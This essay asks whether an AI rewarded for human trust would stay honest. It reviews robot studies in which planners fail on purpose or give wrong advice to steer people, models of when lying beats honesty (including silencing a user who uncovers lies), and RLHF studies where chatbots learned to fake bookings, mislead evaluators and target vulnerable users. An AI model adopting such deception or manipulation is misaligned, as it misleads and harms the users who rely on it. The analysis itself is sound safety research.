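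The agent often can't observe the whole state. A robot clearing a table with a person can see which objects are left but not how much she trusts it, although her trust affects what she does next. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent keeps a probability for each possible value of whatever it can't see and updates these probabilities after every observation. An action can then be worth taking because it reveals how much the person trusts the robot, or because it changes her trust.

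*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, describes a table-clearing robot of this kind. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object herself. The team earns points when the robot succeeds, may lose points when it drops something, and gets none when the person steps in.

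The robot has to predict when people will step in. Chen and colleagues assumed that a person's trust affects how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed. If she puts this probability at *b*, letting the robot continue is worth

x = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

and she lets it continue with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). We can use their formula to compare a confident person, who puts the robot's chances at 90 per cent, with a doubtful one, who puts them at 50 per cent:

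| Object | Points for success | Points for failure | Confident person lets it continue | Doubtful person lets it continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 71% | 62% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 80% | 27% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 86% | 5% |

Suppose the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be either kind. If it reaches for the glass and she lets it continue, the probability that she is confident rises to about 95 per cent. If she steps in, the probability falls to about 13 per cent. The robot learns much less by reaching for a bottle, because both kinds of person usually allow it.

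Chen and colleagues fitted their model to data from 222 people who did the task online, watching videos of the robot and rating their trust in it from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell most when it had been high. A model in which trust affects people's decisions fitted the data only slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), and it had more adjustable parameters. These data alone are therefore weak evidence that trust determined when people stepped in.

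### A robot that builds trust, and one that maximises it

Chen and colleagues compared a robot that planned with a model of human trust with one that ignored trust, in experiments with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. The robot that ignored trust went for the wine glass first because it was worth the most points. The robot that planned with trust started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

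Teams with the planning robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. In the online experiment, people stepped in 54 per cent less often when the planning robot reached for the can and 31 per cent less often when it reached for the glass. In the laboratory, nobody stopped it from taking the can, and people stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones, which would have helped the robot that began with the hard objects. The planning robot seems to have scored more mainly because it waited until people trusted it before reaching for the glass.

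Neither robot ever failed in these experiments, so more trust was always better for the team. Chen and colleagues then used simulated people, based on their fitted model, to work out what the robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times out of ten. They also let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

The robot that maximised the team's points reached for the can first. As the table shows, this tests trust fairly well, and failing with the can loses less than half as many points as breaking the glass. If the simulated person let the robot continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would be more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

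A robot that maximised trust instead of points reached for the glass at once. Trust was lowest at the start, so people were most likely to step in then and prevent a visible failure. If the robot did fail, it had less trust to lose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised points. With that many runs, even a small difference is statistically significant. This one amounts to about one extra broken glass in every 31 runs. The simulation shows that maximising trust can reduce performance when a robot is bad at something important, but the size of this effect with real people is unknown.

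The robot failed with the bottles on purpose partly because the model represents trust as a single number. The robot could make someone wary about the glass only by making her trust it less in general. Soh and colleagues found that people's trust in a robot differs between types of task, so a real person might conclude only that the robot was bad with bottles. The robot also couldn't speak, and if it could have warned people that it drops glasses, it would have had less need to fail on purpose.

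### How trust rises and falls

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler rule for how trust changes. They represent a person's experience of a robot with two numbers, α for good experience and β for bad:

trust = α / (α + β)

After task *n*, the numbers change as follows:

αₙ₊₁ = αₙ + wˢpₙ

βₙ₊₁ = βₙ + wᶠ(1 − pₙ)

Here *p*ₙ is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed. The weight of a success is *w*ˢ, and the weight of a failure, which is usually larger, is *w*ᶠ. With weights of 10 and 20, a success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β. Someone who starts with α at 100 and β at 50 has trust of 100/150, or 0.67. One success raises it to 110/160, or 0.69, while one failure lowers it to 100/170, or 0.59.

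Each new experience matters less as the totals grow, so trust settles down. If the robot succeeds with probability *r*, trust approaches

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

With the same weights, a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time ends up with a trust of 0.67, and one that succeeds half the time ends up with 0.33. If we read trust as an estimate of how often the robot will succeed, people in this model remain too distrustful of any imperfect robot, however long they work with it.

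Guo and Yang tested the rule on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats in 100 trials, and participants reported their trust after each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang gave the model each person's first ten trust reports and then every tenth one. With only every 25th report after the first ten, its error rose to 0.085. They also ran one of the earlier models, OPTIMo, without the data on people's interventions that it normally uses.

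Guo and Yang found that some people did not follow the rule, including "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fits the same kind of model to 130 people and again finds three types of trust dynamics. A robot that used one set of weights for everybody would wrongly estimate that it had gained the trust of disbelievers, and would collect reward for it.

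### Wrong advice on purpose

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, used this rule to simulate a robot that searches 15 sites in a town with a human partner. The robot scans each site for threats and recommends whether she should put on protective gear. The gear is heavy and slows her down, but without it a threat will injure her. Combining their figures for injury and time gives these costs for one site:

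| | With gear | Without gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

She should therefore wear the gear if the probability of a threat is above about 47 per cent.

In the simulation, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust. Guo and colleagues tried two assumptions about what she does otherwise. Under one, she ignores the robot and decides using the intelligence reports she had before the mission, and under the other, she does the opposite of what it recommends.

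A robot that optimizes only for the mission will mislead distrustful people if they do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose her trust is one third and the site is certainly safe. If the robot correctly tells her to leave the gear off, she puts it on two times out of three, and the average cost is about 35. Telling her to wear the gear lowers the average cost to about 21, because she usually leaves it off.

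When she finds no threat, she sees that the advice was wrong and her trust falls. At the next site she is even more likely to do the opposite, which makes her easier to steer. Very low trust is as useful to this robot as very high trust, because it can predict her behaviour in both cases. The worst level is 0.5, where the robot can least predict whether she will follow its advice or do the opposite. Failures change trust more than successes do, so the robot has a reason to lower her trust on purpose to move it away from 0.5 faster. If α and β are both 75, a success raises trust only to 0.53, while a failure lowers it to 0.44.

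If distrustful people ignore the robot, it gains nothing by giving wrong advice. Its plans favor high trust because its sensors are more accurate than the reports. When Guo and colleagues had the robot plan as though the reports were more accurate, its plans favored low trust. This is sensible if the robot's goal is mission success and it judges danger less accurately than the reports do.

To discourage the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a trust reward. They did not want the robot to maximise trust alone, and cited Chen and colleagues' result. They described that result as a finding from a human-subject study, but it came from simulated runs. The reward is a bonus for each site where the robot's recommendation matches what is there. It falls from about 30 points at the first site to 15 at the third and almost nothing at the last. The bonus does not measure trust, but accurate advice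 always raises trust in this model. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, though at the last site it still misled people who distrusted it.

These are the average results of 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Robot assumes distrustful people | They actually | Score and final trust, no trust reward | Score and final trust, with trust reward |
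|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Ignore it | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
| Ignore it | Do the opposite | −878, 0.48 | −877, 0.48 |
| Ignore it | Ignore it | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |

When people did the opposite and the robot expected this, the trust reward raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 and worsened the score from −768 to −833, about 8 per cent. Trust had started at 0.33, so the reward mainly kept it from falling. When initial trust was 0.67, the reward raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63 and worsened the score by only 3 points.

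A robot that assumed people would ignore it reached trust of 0.48 without any trust reward, because it had no reason to mislead them. Even a robot that knew exactly how dangerous each site was could only be right about three times in four, because the presence of a threat is partly luck. Starting from α at 50 and β at 100, that success rate over 15 sites gives trust of 0.48 under the rule above. (The 2021 paper misprints the rule, with success and failure swapped, but the results fit the version given here.)

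The table also makes the trust reward look less useful than Guo and colleagues suggest. Suppose a designer doesn't know what distrustful people will do. If fewer than about 47 per cent of them do the opposite, she gets the best average score from a robot that assumes they ignore it. If more do, she gets it from the manipulative robot. The trust reward never gives the best score, and it produces less trust than assuming that people ignore the robot.

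All the people in these missions were simulated. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but no evidence that people in danger do the opposite of what a robot recommends. Their simulated people also never noticed that the robot was reliably wrong. A real person who noticed could do the opposite of what it recommended every time, and would then be relying on a robot she did not trust.

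It is also unclear how often people would start with such low trust. Guo and Yang's participants were generally positive about the drones from the start. But Mangalindan and colleagues estimated a 94 per cent probability that a participant in their hospital game started with low trust, and suggested that the participants' age and the robot's failures in the practice rounds might explain this.

### Rewarding changes in trust

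The size of the 2021 bonus was a guess, and nothing limited how much it could harm the mission. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for a trust reward with a cost that a designer can cap in advance. They used a potential, written Φ, which is a number attached to each state. If the designer gives higher potentials to states with more trust, she can reward the robot after each round with

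γ × (new potential) − (old potential)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total over three rounds is

(0.9Φ₂ − Φ₁) + 0.9(0.9Φ₃ − Φ₂) + 0.81(0.9Φ₄ − Φ₃) = 0.729Φ₄ − Φ₁

The potentials in the middle cancel out, or telescope, so the total over *N* rounds is γᴺΦₙ₊₁ − Φ₁, where *n* = *N*. The robot can't change Φ₁, so only the trust it ends with can affect its choices. It gains nothing by raising trust halfway through and then letting it fall back. The trust-maximiser's goal, by contrast, counts trust in every year.

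The same cancellation limits the harm to the task. Let *V*\* be the expected task reward of the policy that is best for the task alone, and *F*\* its expected final potential. Let *V*′ and *F*′ be the same quantities for the policy that is best once the trust reward is added. Since no policy does better on the combined reward,

V′ + γᴺF′ ≥ V\* + γᴺF\*

and therefore

V\* − V′ ≤ γᴺ(F′ − F\*)

The left-hand side is the task performance lost by adding the trust reward. The right-hand side is at most γᴺ times the gap between the highest and lowest possible final potentials. To limit the loss to ε, a designer can therefore keep that gap at or below ε / γᴺ. For example, with 15 rounds, γ = 0.9 and an acceptable loss of 30 points, the gap can be up to about 146 points.

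The theorem limits the loss but does not guarantee any gain in trust. Unless the designer enlarges the potential to compensate, the trust reward also has less influence as the task gets longer, because γᴺ approaches zero. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that in a task with no end, a reward of this form does not change which policy is best, so it would be a poor way to make an AI that operates indefinitely seek trust.

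Guo and colleagues tried the method on a similar search mission, again with simulated people who did the opposite of what the robot advised when they distrusted it. At the first site, the robot estimated a 6 per cent chance of danger, so honest advice was to leave the gear off. Without a trust reward, it reversed this advice once trust fell below about one half. As Guo and colleagues allowed a larger loss, the robot gave honest advice to more of the people who distrusted it, and with an allowance of 300 points it was honest in most cases. That allowance is large, since the penalty for sending someone into a dangerous site without gear is 110 points.

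The potential they used depends only on α, so it rises with successes but doesn't change with failures. This works if the number of tasks is fixed, because each extra success then means one fewer failure. A robot that could choose how many tasks to attempt might raise its final potential by attempting more, regardless of how many it failed.

Guo and colleagues also found that with a large trust reward, the robot's expected total was higher when it started with people who trusted it less. They suggested that such people give the robot more opportunity to earn the reward. A simpler explanation is that the formula for the total subtracts the starting potential. A robot assigned to one partner can't exploit this, but one that could choose its users would have an incentive to seek out people who have had few good experiences with it.

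The method could also reward calibration by favouring movement towards a chosen level of trust, if the designer knew what level the robot deserved.

### Drivers who took advantage of a trusted car

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested a conflict between trust and performance with 30 participants in a driving simulator. Each participant met an automated car trying to merge into their lane. The hidden state was the participant's belief about whether the car would give way.

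Each participant drove 20 rounds against each of three versions of the car. One planned to be predictable and accommodating, which Mun and colleagues treat as seeking trust. Another planned to be unpredictable and assertive, so that drivers would hold back. The third switched between these strategies, becoming unpredictable when too few of its merges succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

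On a seven-point scale, participants' median trust that the car would behave safely was 5 for the predictable version, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the unpredictable one. But drivers took advantage of the predictable car by giving way to it less than to the others, increasingly so as the rounds went on. They gave way to the adaptive car about as much as to the unpredictable one.

These results support the idea that the most trusted policy may not be the most effective one. But unlike in the table-clearing task, the car and the driver were competing for the same stretch of road, so the driver often gained what the car lost. It is also unclear from the study whether drivers trusted the car more because they could predict it or because it let them go first.

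### Trust that depends on more than performance

In the table-clearing and search models, trust changes only with the robot's performance. Guo and colleagues described their 2021 model as "primarily ability-centric" and suggested that later models include benevolence and integrity. Chen and colleagues assumed that people would not expect the robot to deceive them. If a robot in one of these models gives wrong advice on purpose, the simulated person's trust falls just as it would after an honest mistake. None of the models has a separate variable for affective trust.

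The subtitle of *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that these omissions matter. Participants searched for symbols with a robot, then took a test in which it recommended an answer to each item before they responded. They got no feedback on the test, so some may not have known when the robot was wrong. If attentiveness does make up for errors, a robot using Guo and Yang's rule would underestimate how much people trusted it after a mistake.

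In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) modelled what people assume about a robot's motives. They call a person trusting if she doesn't know the robot's objective and assumes that it isn't acting to influence her. In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds, and each can carry up to two plates per round. Both gain a point for every plate on the table, but each would rather the other carried the plates.

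If the person knows that carrying takes the robot little effort, the robot brings two plates in each round and she brings none. After subtracting effort, the robot scores 2.4 and she scores 4. If she doesn't know this but is trusting, the robot does better by bringing one plate and then stopping, because she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The robot's score rises to 2.8, hers falls to 2, and they bring one plate fewer in total. A person who realises that the robot may be trying to influence her can avoid this if she already has good reason to think that carrying is easy for it. If she has no idea how hard carrying is for it, the robot can still mislead her.

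Such behaviour does not always harm the person. In another simulation, the robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way so that she would take over, and this lowered the total cost for both of them.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pole on a cart with help from a robot. In some trials the robot began by pushing the pole off balance, to make people do more of the work. Participants did do more, but the pole stayed upright for less time. They felt they understood this robot about as well as one that always helped (5.05 and 5.45 out of 7). But they were much less likely to think it wanted to keep the pole upright (3.45 compared with 5.60), although that was one of its aims. Losey and Sadigh had scripted the push, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can mislead people. The evidence that a planning robot would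 choose this behaviour comes from their simulations.

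## Whether a trust-maximising AI would be honest

The proposers argued that an AI that wants trust for its own sake might gain more of it over time by being honest than by lying, even if nobody required honesty.

### The case for honesty

The argument starts from the premise that trust is hard to gain and easy to lose. The proposers compared it to a tree that grows slowly but can be cut down in minutes. The robot experiments give this some support, since failures usually lowered people's trust more than successes raised it. But those failures were mistakes, not lies, and a single failure did not eliminate a person's trust.

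The proposal also assumes that people eventually discover lies, for instance when a promise is broken. Trust gained by deception should therefore become less stable over time, while an honest AI has nothing to hide and can continue indefinitely.

Their last premise concerns motive. A politician needs voters' trust only until the election, and a scammer needs his victim's trust for even less time. Both have what they wanted by the time anyone finds out. An AI whose final goal is trust always needs to keep it, so being found out would always set back its goal.

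The proposers concluded that honesty could be the best strategy under certain conditions, but they noted that people sometimes trust a liar again, that trust in an honest AI may level off below the trust a liar first gains, and that a rival can ruin an honest AI with false accusations. Honesty should help an AI cooperate with people and other AIs, but a dishonest AI of equal power might gain trust faster and use the extra resources against the honest one. An honest trust-maximiser might therefore try to stop anyone from building deceptive AIs, and the proposers thought it could end up as a "benevolent dictator".

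### A worked model

The strength of the argument depends on how likely people are to discover a lie and how much weight the AI gives to the future. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a deceptive AI has trust of 0.9 until people discover the deception, and 0.1 from then on. If the chance of discovery in each step is *h*, the chance that the AI is still undiscovered at step *t* is (1 − h)ᵗ, and its expected trust is 0.1 + 0.8(1 − h)ᵗ. An honest AI starts with no trust and builds it up to nearly 0.8, so that its trust at step *t* is 0.8(1 − 0.9ᵗ). Adding up all future steps with discount factor γ gives

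deception = 0.1 / (1 − γ) + 0.8 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

honesty = 0.8 / (1 − γ) − 0.8 / (1 − 0.9γ)

| Discount factor | Chance of discovery per step | Honesty | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 72.7 | 23.4 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 72.7 | 82.8 |

Honesty is clearly the better strategy in the first row, but an impatient AI does better by lying, and so does a patient one that people rarely catch. With a 5% chance of discovery, honesty is better only if γ is above about 0.95. With γ at 0.99, it is better only if the chance of discovery is above about 0.28% per step.

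False accusations can reverse the result in the first row. If an honest AI also had a 5% chance per step of permanently losing its reputation, with its trust falling to 0.1, honesty would be worth only 16.6. The argument therefore requires people to catch liars more often than they wrongly condemn honest AIs.

The AI can influence these numbers. The proposers noted that it could make lies easier to uncover, for example by strengthening law enforcement, but also that greater intelligence makes deception easier and isn't needed for honesty. An extremely powerful AI might fool people as easily as a master fools his dog. They thought such an AI would probably have been honest for some time before becoming that powerful, and they were unsure what would motivate it to start deceiving people.

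In the model, an honest AI can start lying just because the chance of discovery falls. With γ at 0.99, an AI that has built up trust of 0.8 expects a further 80 in discounted trust from staying honest, and it gains by switching to lying once the chance of discovery drops below about 0.14%. That is half the level below which it would have lied from the start, so a good reputation makes lying less attractive. But until the AI switches, its users would see the same behaviour as from an AI that valued honesty.

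The model also allows only two policies, always lying and never lying, but a real system could decide case by case. Suppose an AI with trust of 0.8 has made a mistake. Admitting it would lower trust by 0.1 for ten steps, which reduces total discounted trust by about 0.96. If the AI denies the mistake and people find out at once, trust falls to 0.1 permanently, which reduces the total by 70. Denial therefore yields more expected trust whenever the chance of discovery is below about 1.4%. Such an AI would tell the truth about anything people could easily check, but it might lie about other things.

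### Readers' objections

One reader objected that the AI would stop being honest once it was confident it could game the measure of trust. In the model, an AI that could keep its measured trust at 0.9 whatever people thought of it would collect 90, compared with 72.7 if it were honest. The reader also pointed out that training may produce a system with a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Trust would then be only a means to that goal, and the argument from motive would no longer apply.

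Another reader thought the proposers overestimated what a liar loses. Political followers who discover that their favourite leader has lied usually keep supporting him because they have decided that he is on their side. The proposers answered that trust has two dimensions. Vladimir Putin's followers may not believe everything he says, but they trust that he is good for them and would feel betrayed only if he acted against their interests. This is a reasonable account of loyalty, but it concedes most of the objection. If the reward counts people's trust that an AI is good for them, the AI can lie to its supporters without losing much of that trust, as long as they think they benefit. In the first row of the table, deception scores higher than honesty (73.4 against 72.7) if discovery lowers trust only to 0.7 instead of 0.1.

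One reader feared that a trust-maximising AI would kill everyone before they discovered its lies. The proposers replied that this would stop total trust from growing, but the AI might still gain by silencing a few people. Suppose one user learns that the AI has been lying and could tell a thousand others, which would reduce their combined trust from 900 to 100. Her own trust is now only 0.1, so by getting rid of her the AI would lose 0.1 and avoid losing 800.

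That reader worried mostly that systems that learn by trial and error might settle for the first strategy that works. The proposers agreed that this could happen. In the first row of the table, trust in the honest AI does not overtake expected trust in the deceptive AI until step 12, so a system that judged strategies by their early results would never learn that honesty was better.

Finally, a reader feared that a trust-maximiser would split humanity into camps, because groups disagree about what deserves trust. An AI that some people saw as hostile and others as a benefactor might be more dangerous than one hostile to everybody. The proposers replied that dividing people would go against the goal of being trusted by all, and that divisions can heal, as they briefly seemed to in Germany after 1990. The reader answered that many East Germans felt cheated by reunification, and that people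 can gain some goods, such as social status, only at others' expense. The proposers thought people could accept losing such contests if they trusted the referee. The reader pointed out that a referee for the whole world would be a dictator, and the proposers did not dispute this.

Dividing people may be compatible with maximising trust. Suppose a balanced message earns trust of 0.6 from each of two hostile groups, while telling each group that it is right earns 0.9. The AI gains from the contradictory messages as long as neither group learns what the other was told, so it also gains from keeping them hostile.

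### Why cognitive and affective trust may separate

Rewarding whichever kind of trust is easier to measure may not avoid these problems. Cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.69 among co-workers in the studies that Legood and colleagues pooled, but an optimiser can weaken or break such a correlation.

Part of the problem is statistical. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, points out that the best basketball players are tall but not the tallest people, and that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best. Other qualities also matter, and someone extreme on one is probably less extreme on the rest. If two quantities follow the usual bell-shaped distribution and correlate at *r*, a case *z* standard deviations above average on one is expected to be *r* × *z* above average on the other. Lewis calls this multiplier R-square, but it is the correlation itself.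 At a correlation of 0.7, a chatbot four standard deviations above average on affective trust would be expected to be about 2.8 above on cognitive trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this shortfall "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The effect is fairly mild, because choosing the chatbot with the highest affective trust still tends to raise cognitive trust.

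The more serious kind is what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls "extremal Goodhart", in which optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation existed. Cognitive and affective trust may correlate among colleagues partly because conscientious people tend to do their work well and notice when someone is struggling. Showing concern also takes a person time and effort. A chatbot can easily send every user a caring message, whether or not its answers are correct, and the language models that researchers trained to be warmer made more mistakes.

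*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this idea. A reward function is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal when the system follows a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the system do worse at the true goal than the base policy did. In one of the paper's tests, a few automated cars influenced traffic in a simulator. Average speed was a good proxy for short commutes when the cars drove roughly as people do. When the cars optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy.

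Mathematicians have studied how bad this can get by writing the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Here *M* might be measured trust, *G* the trust people would have if they knew all the facts, and ξ everything else that moves the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome of optimising *M* depends on how often *G* and ξ take extreme values. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme successes, *M* and *G* can be negatively correlated among the highest values of *M*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases, from "benign", in which optimising the measure still helps, through "weak", in which it stops helping, to "strong", in which it does harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a result for one case, where *G* and ξ are independent and extreme errors are much more common than extreme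 successes. As the required score rises without limit, the expected value of *G* falls back to its ordinary average, because nearly all very high scores come from large errors.

These theorems concern scores that can rise without limit, so they do not apply directly to a trust rating between 0 and 1. A similar problem can still arise near the top of the scale. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose one in a million possible policies achieves almost perfect trust by being almost perfectly trustworthy, and one in ten thousand achieves it by manipulation. A designer who picks at random from the policies with almost perfect trust will then get a manipulative one about 99 per cent of the time.

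### Language models trained for approval

The closest evidence from AI systems in wide use comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Approval of an answer differs from trust, but both depend on what people believe about the AI.

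Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. Another language model usually played the users and rated the conversations. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and got an error message the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

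Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users willing to reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a designer could not easily check the model's honesty by reading its reasoning.

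These experiments mainly test short-sighted optimisers. Conversations lasted one or two turns and ended before the user who believed a false flight booking could discover the truth. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns and did not see significantly more harmful behaviour, but training was too unstable to show what a competent long-term optimiser would do. The users were also simulated, and some were unrealistic. The experiments show that a system can learn to deceive for approval, but not whether it would still do so if people later found out.

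In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small models, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. Real people judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for question answering, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 for programming, while correctness hardly changed. Evaluators were also misled more often. Among cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one of the question-answering rewards, and by 18.3 points for programming.

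The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. Evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), so they would probably have caught more errors with more time. But one of the question-answering rewards was based on judgements made without a time limit, and training on it still produced a more misleading model.

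OpenAI had a similar problem with a public product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

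This episode partly supports the proposers, since the flattery came to light within days, but the company was responding to a problem that was obvious across millions of conversations, and an individual user may never notice it. *Position* (2026) cites reports of delusional spirals, in which a chatbot kept affirming a frightened user's interpretation of events and the user took its ordinary supportive language as further evidence that the interpretation was true. If these reports are accurate, the people who trust a chatbot most may sometimes be the least likely to notice when it misleads them.

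Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p* before training. When training pressure β is weak, the probability changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

If *p* is 0.3, β is 0.2 and agreement earns 0.5 more reward on average than correction, agreement rises by about 2 percentage points. If correction earns more on average, agreement falls. Under strong training, though, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement rise even if correction earns more on average. The same mathematics applies to any behaviour, so weak training on a trust score would increase lying if lies earned higher scores on average than honest answers to the same questions.

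Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, which base their scores on approval, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, agreeing with the user earned a higher average reward than correcting them. When they selected the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the remaining majority.

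Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the cause in people's judgements. They used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user in three large collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreement is often appropriate, and that the preference for it was often strongest in those cases. The second point fits one of the collections, Chatbot Arena, rather badly, since the margin there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries, the margin for invalid moral claims was slightly negative. Whether training on approval rewards flattery therefore seems to depend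 a good deal on who gives the approval and what they are asked to judge.

In the same study, giving a model a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A trust-maximiser would have reason to learn a lot about its users, so designers could not assume that a model that behaves well with strangers would behave as well with people it knows.

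### Attempts to repair the goal

The proposers suggested combining several indicators of trust. This helps if the indicators fail for unrelated reasons, but an optimiser can look for actions that raise them all. Intimidation, for instance, could raise survey scores, usage and obedience together. An extra indicator can also do harm by reducing the influence of a better one, as the GPT-4o update shows. An extra check is more useful if it covers something the user cannot see. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which could stop the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking.

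The proposers also suggested rewriting the goal as "maximize the total expected trust in it while always being honest". This requires a definition of honesty that a computer can apply. A ban on lying would allow a question about the weather in New York, because the question contains no false statement. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Wen and colleagues found that a method that had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on their misleading models. A penalty on agreement can also be too strong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model that resists its users' influence may become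 less reliable, because it needs to change its mind when a user is right.

A designer could refuse to count trust won through drugs or pressure. That would rule out some of the worst strategies, but not the false booking, because that user is neither drugged nor pressured and just can't see what happened. She could also exclude trust won through flattery or emotional dependence, but she would then have to say where acceptable persuasion ends.

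The proposers also wanted some kind of self-regulation, so that the AI would know when it had enough trust. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more precise version, in which the AI loses reward for behaving too differently from the base policy. They proved that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal, and that the penalty can be smaller if the proxy correlates better with that goal. The penalty worked in their four realistic test environments. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the usual form of this penalty does not help when extreme errors are common, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different form. Any such penalty would also keep the AI close to familiar behaviour, which may not be enough to reconcile nations, as the proposers hoped it would.

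### Rewarding calibrated trust

A designer could instead penalise any gap between trust and trustworthiness. If *T* is a person's trust and *W* is the AI's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, the penalty is

(T − W)²

An AI with trustworthiness of 0.5 and trust of 0.9 would have a penalty of 0.16. It could remove the penalty by becoming more trustworthy or by persuading people to trust it less. The designer has to calculate the gap between trust and trustworthiness for each user. If half the users trust the AI at 1 and half at 0.2, their average trust of 0.6 matches a trustworthiness of 0.6, although every user is wrong by 0.4.

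The penalty alone gives a useless AI a perfect score if nobody trusts it, so a designer who still wants trust might use

R = T − λ(T − W)²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the AI can make people trust it as much as it likes. It then does best at T = W + 1/(2λ), as long as this is no more than 1. With λ at 5, the AI wants people to trust it 0.1 more than it deserves. A larger λ reduces the excess but never removes it.

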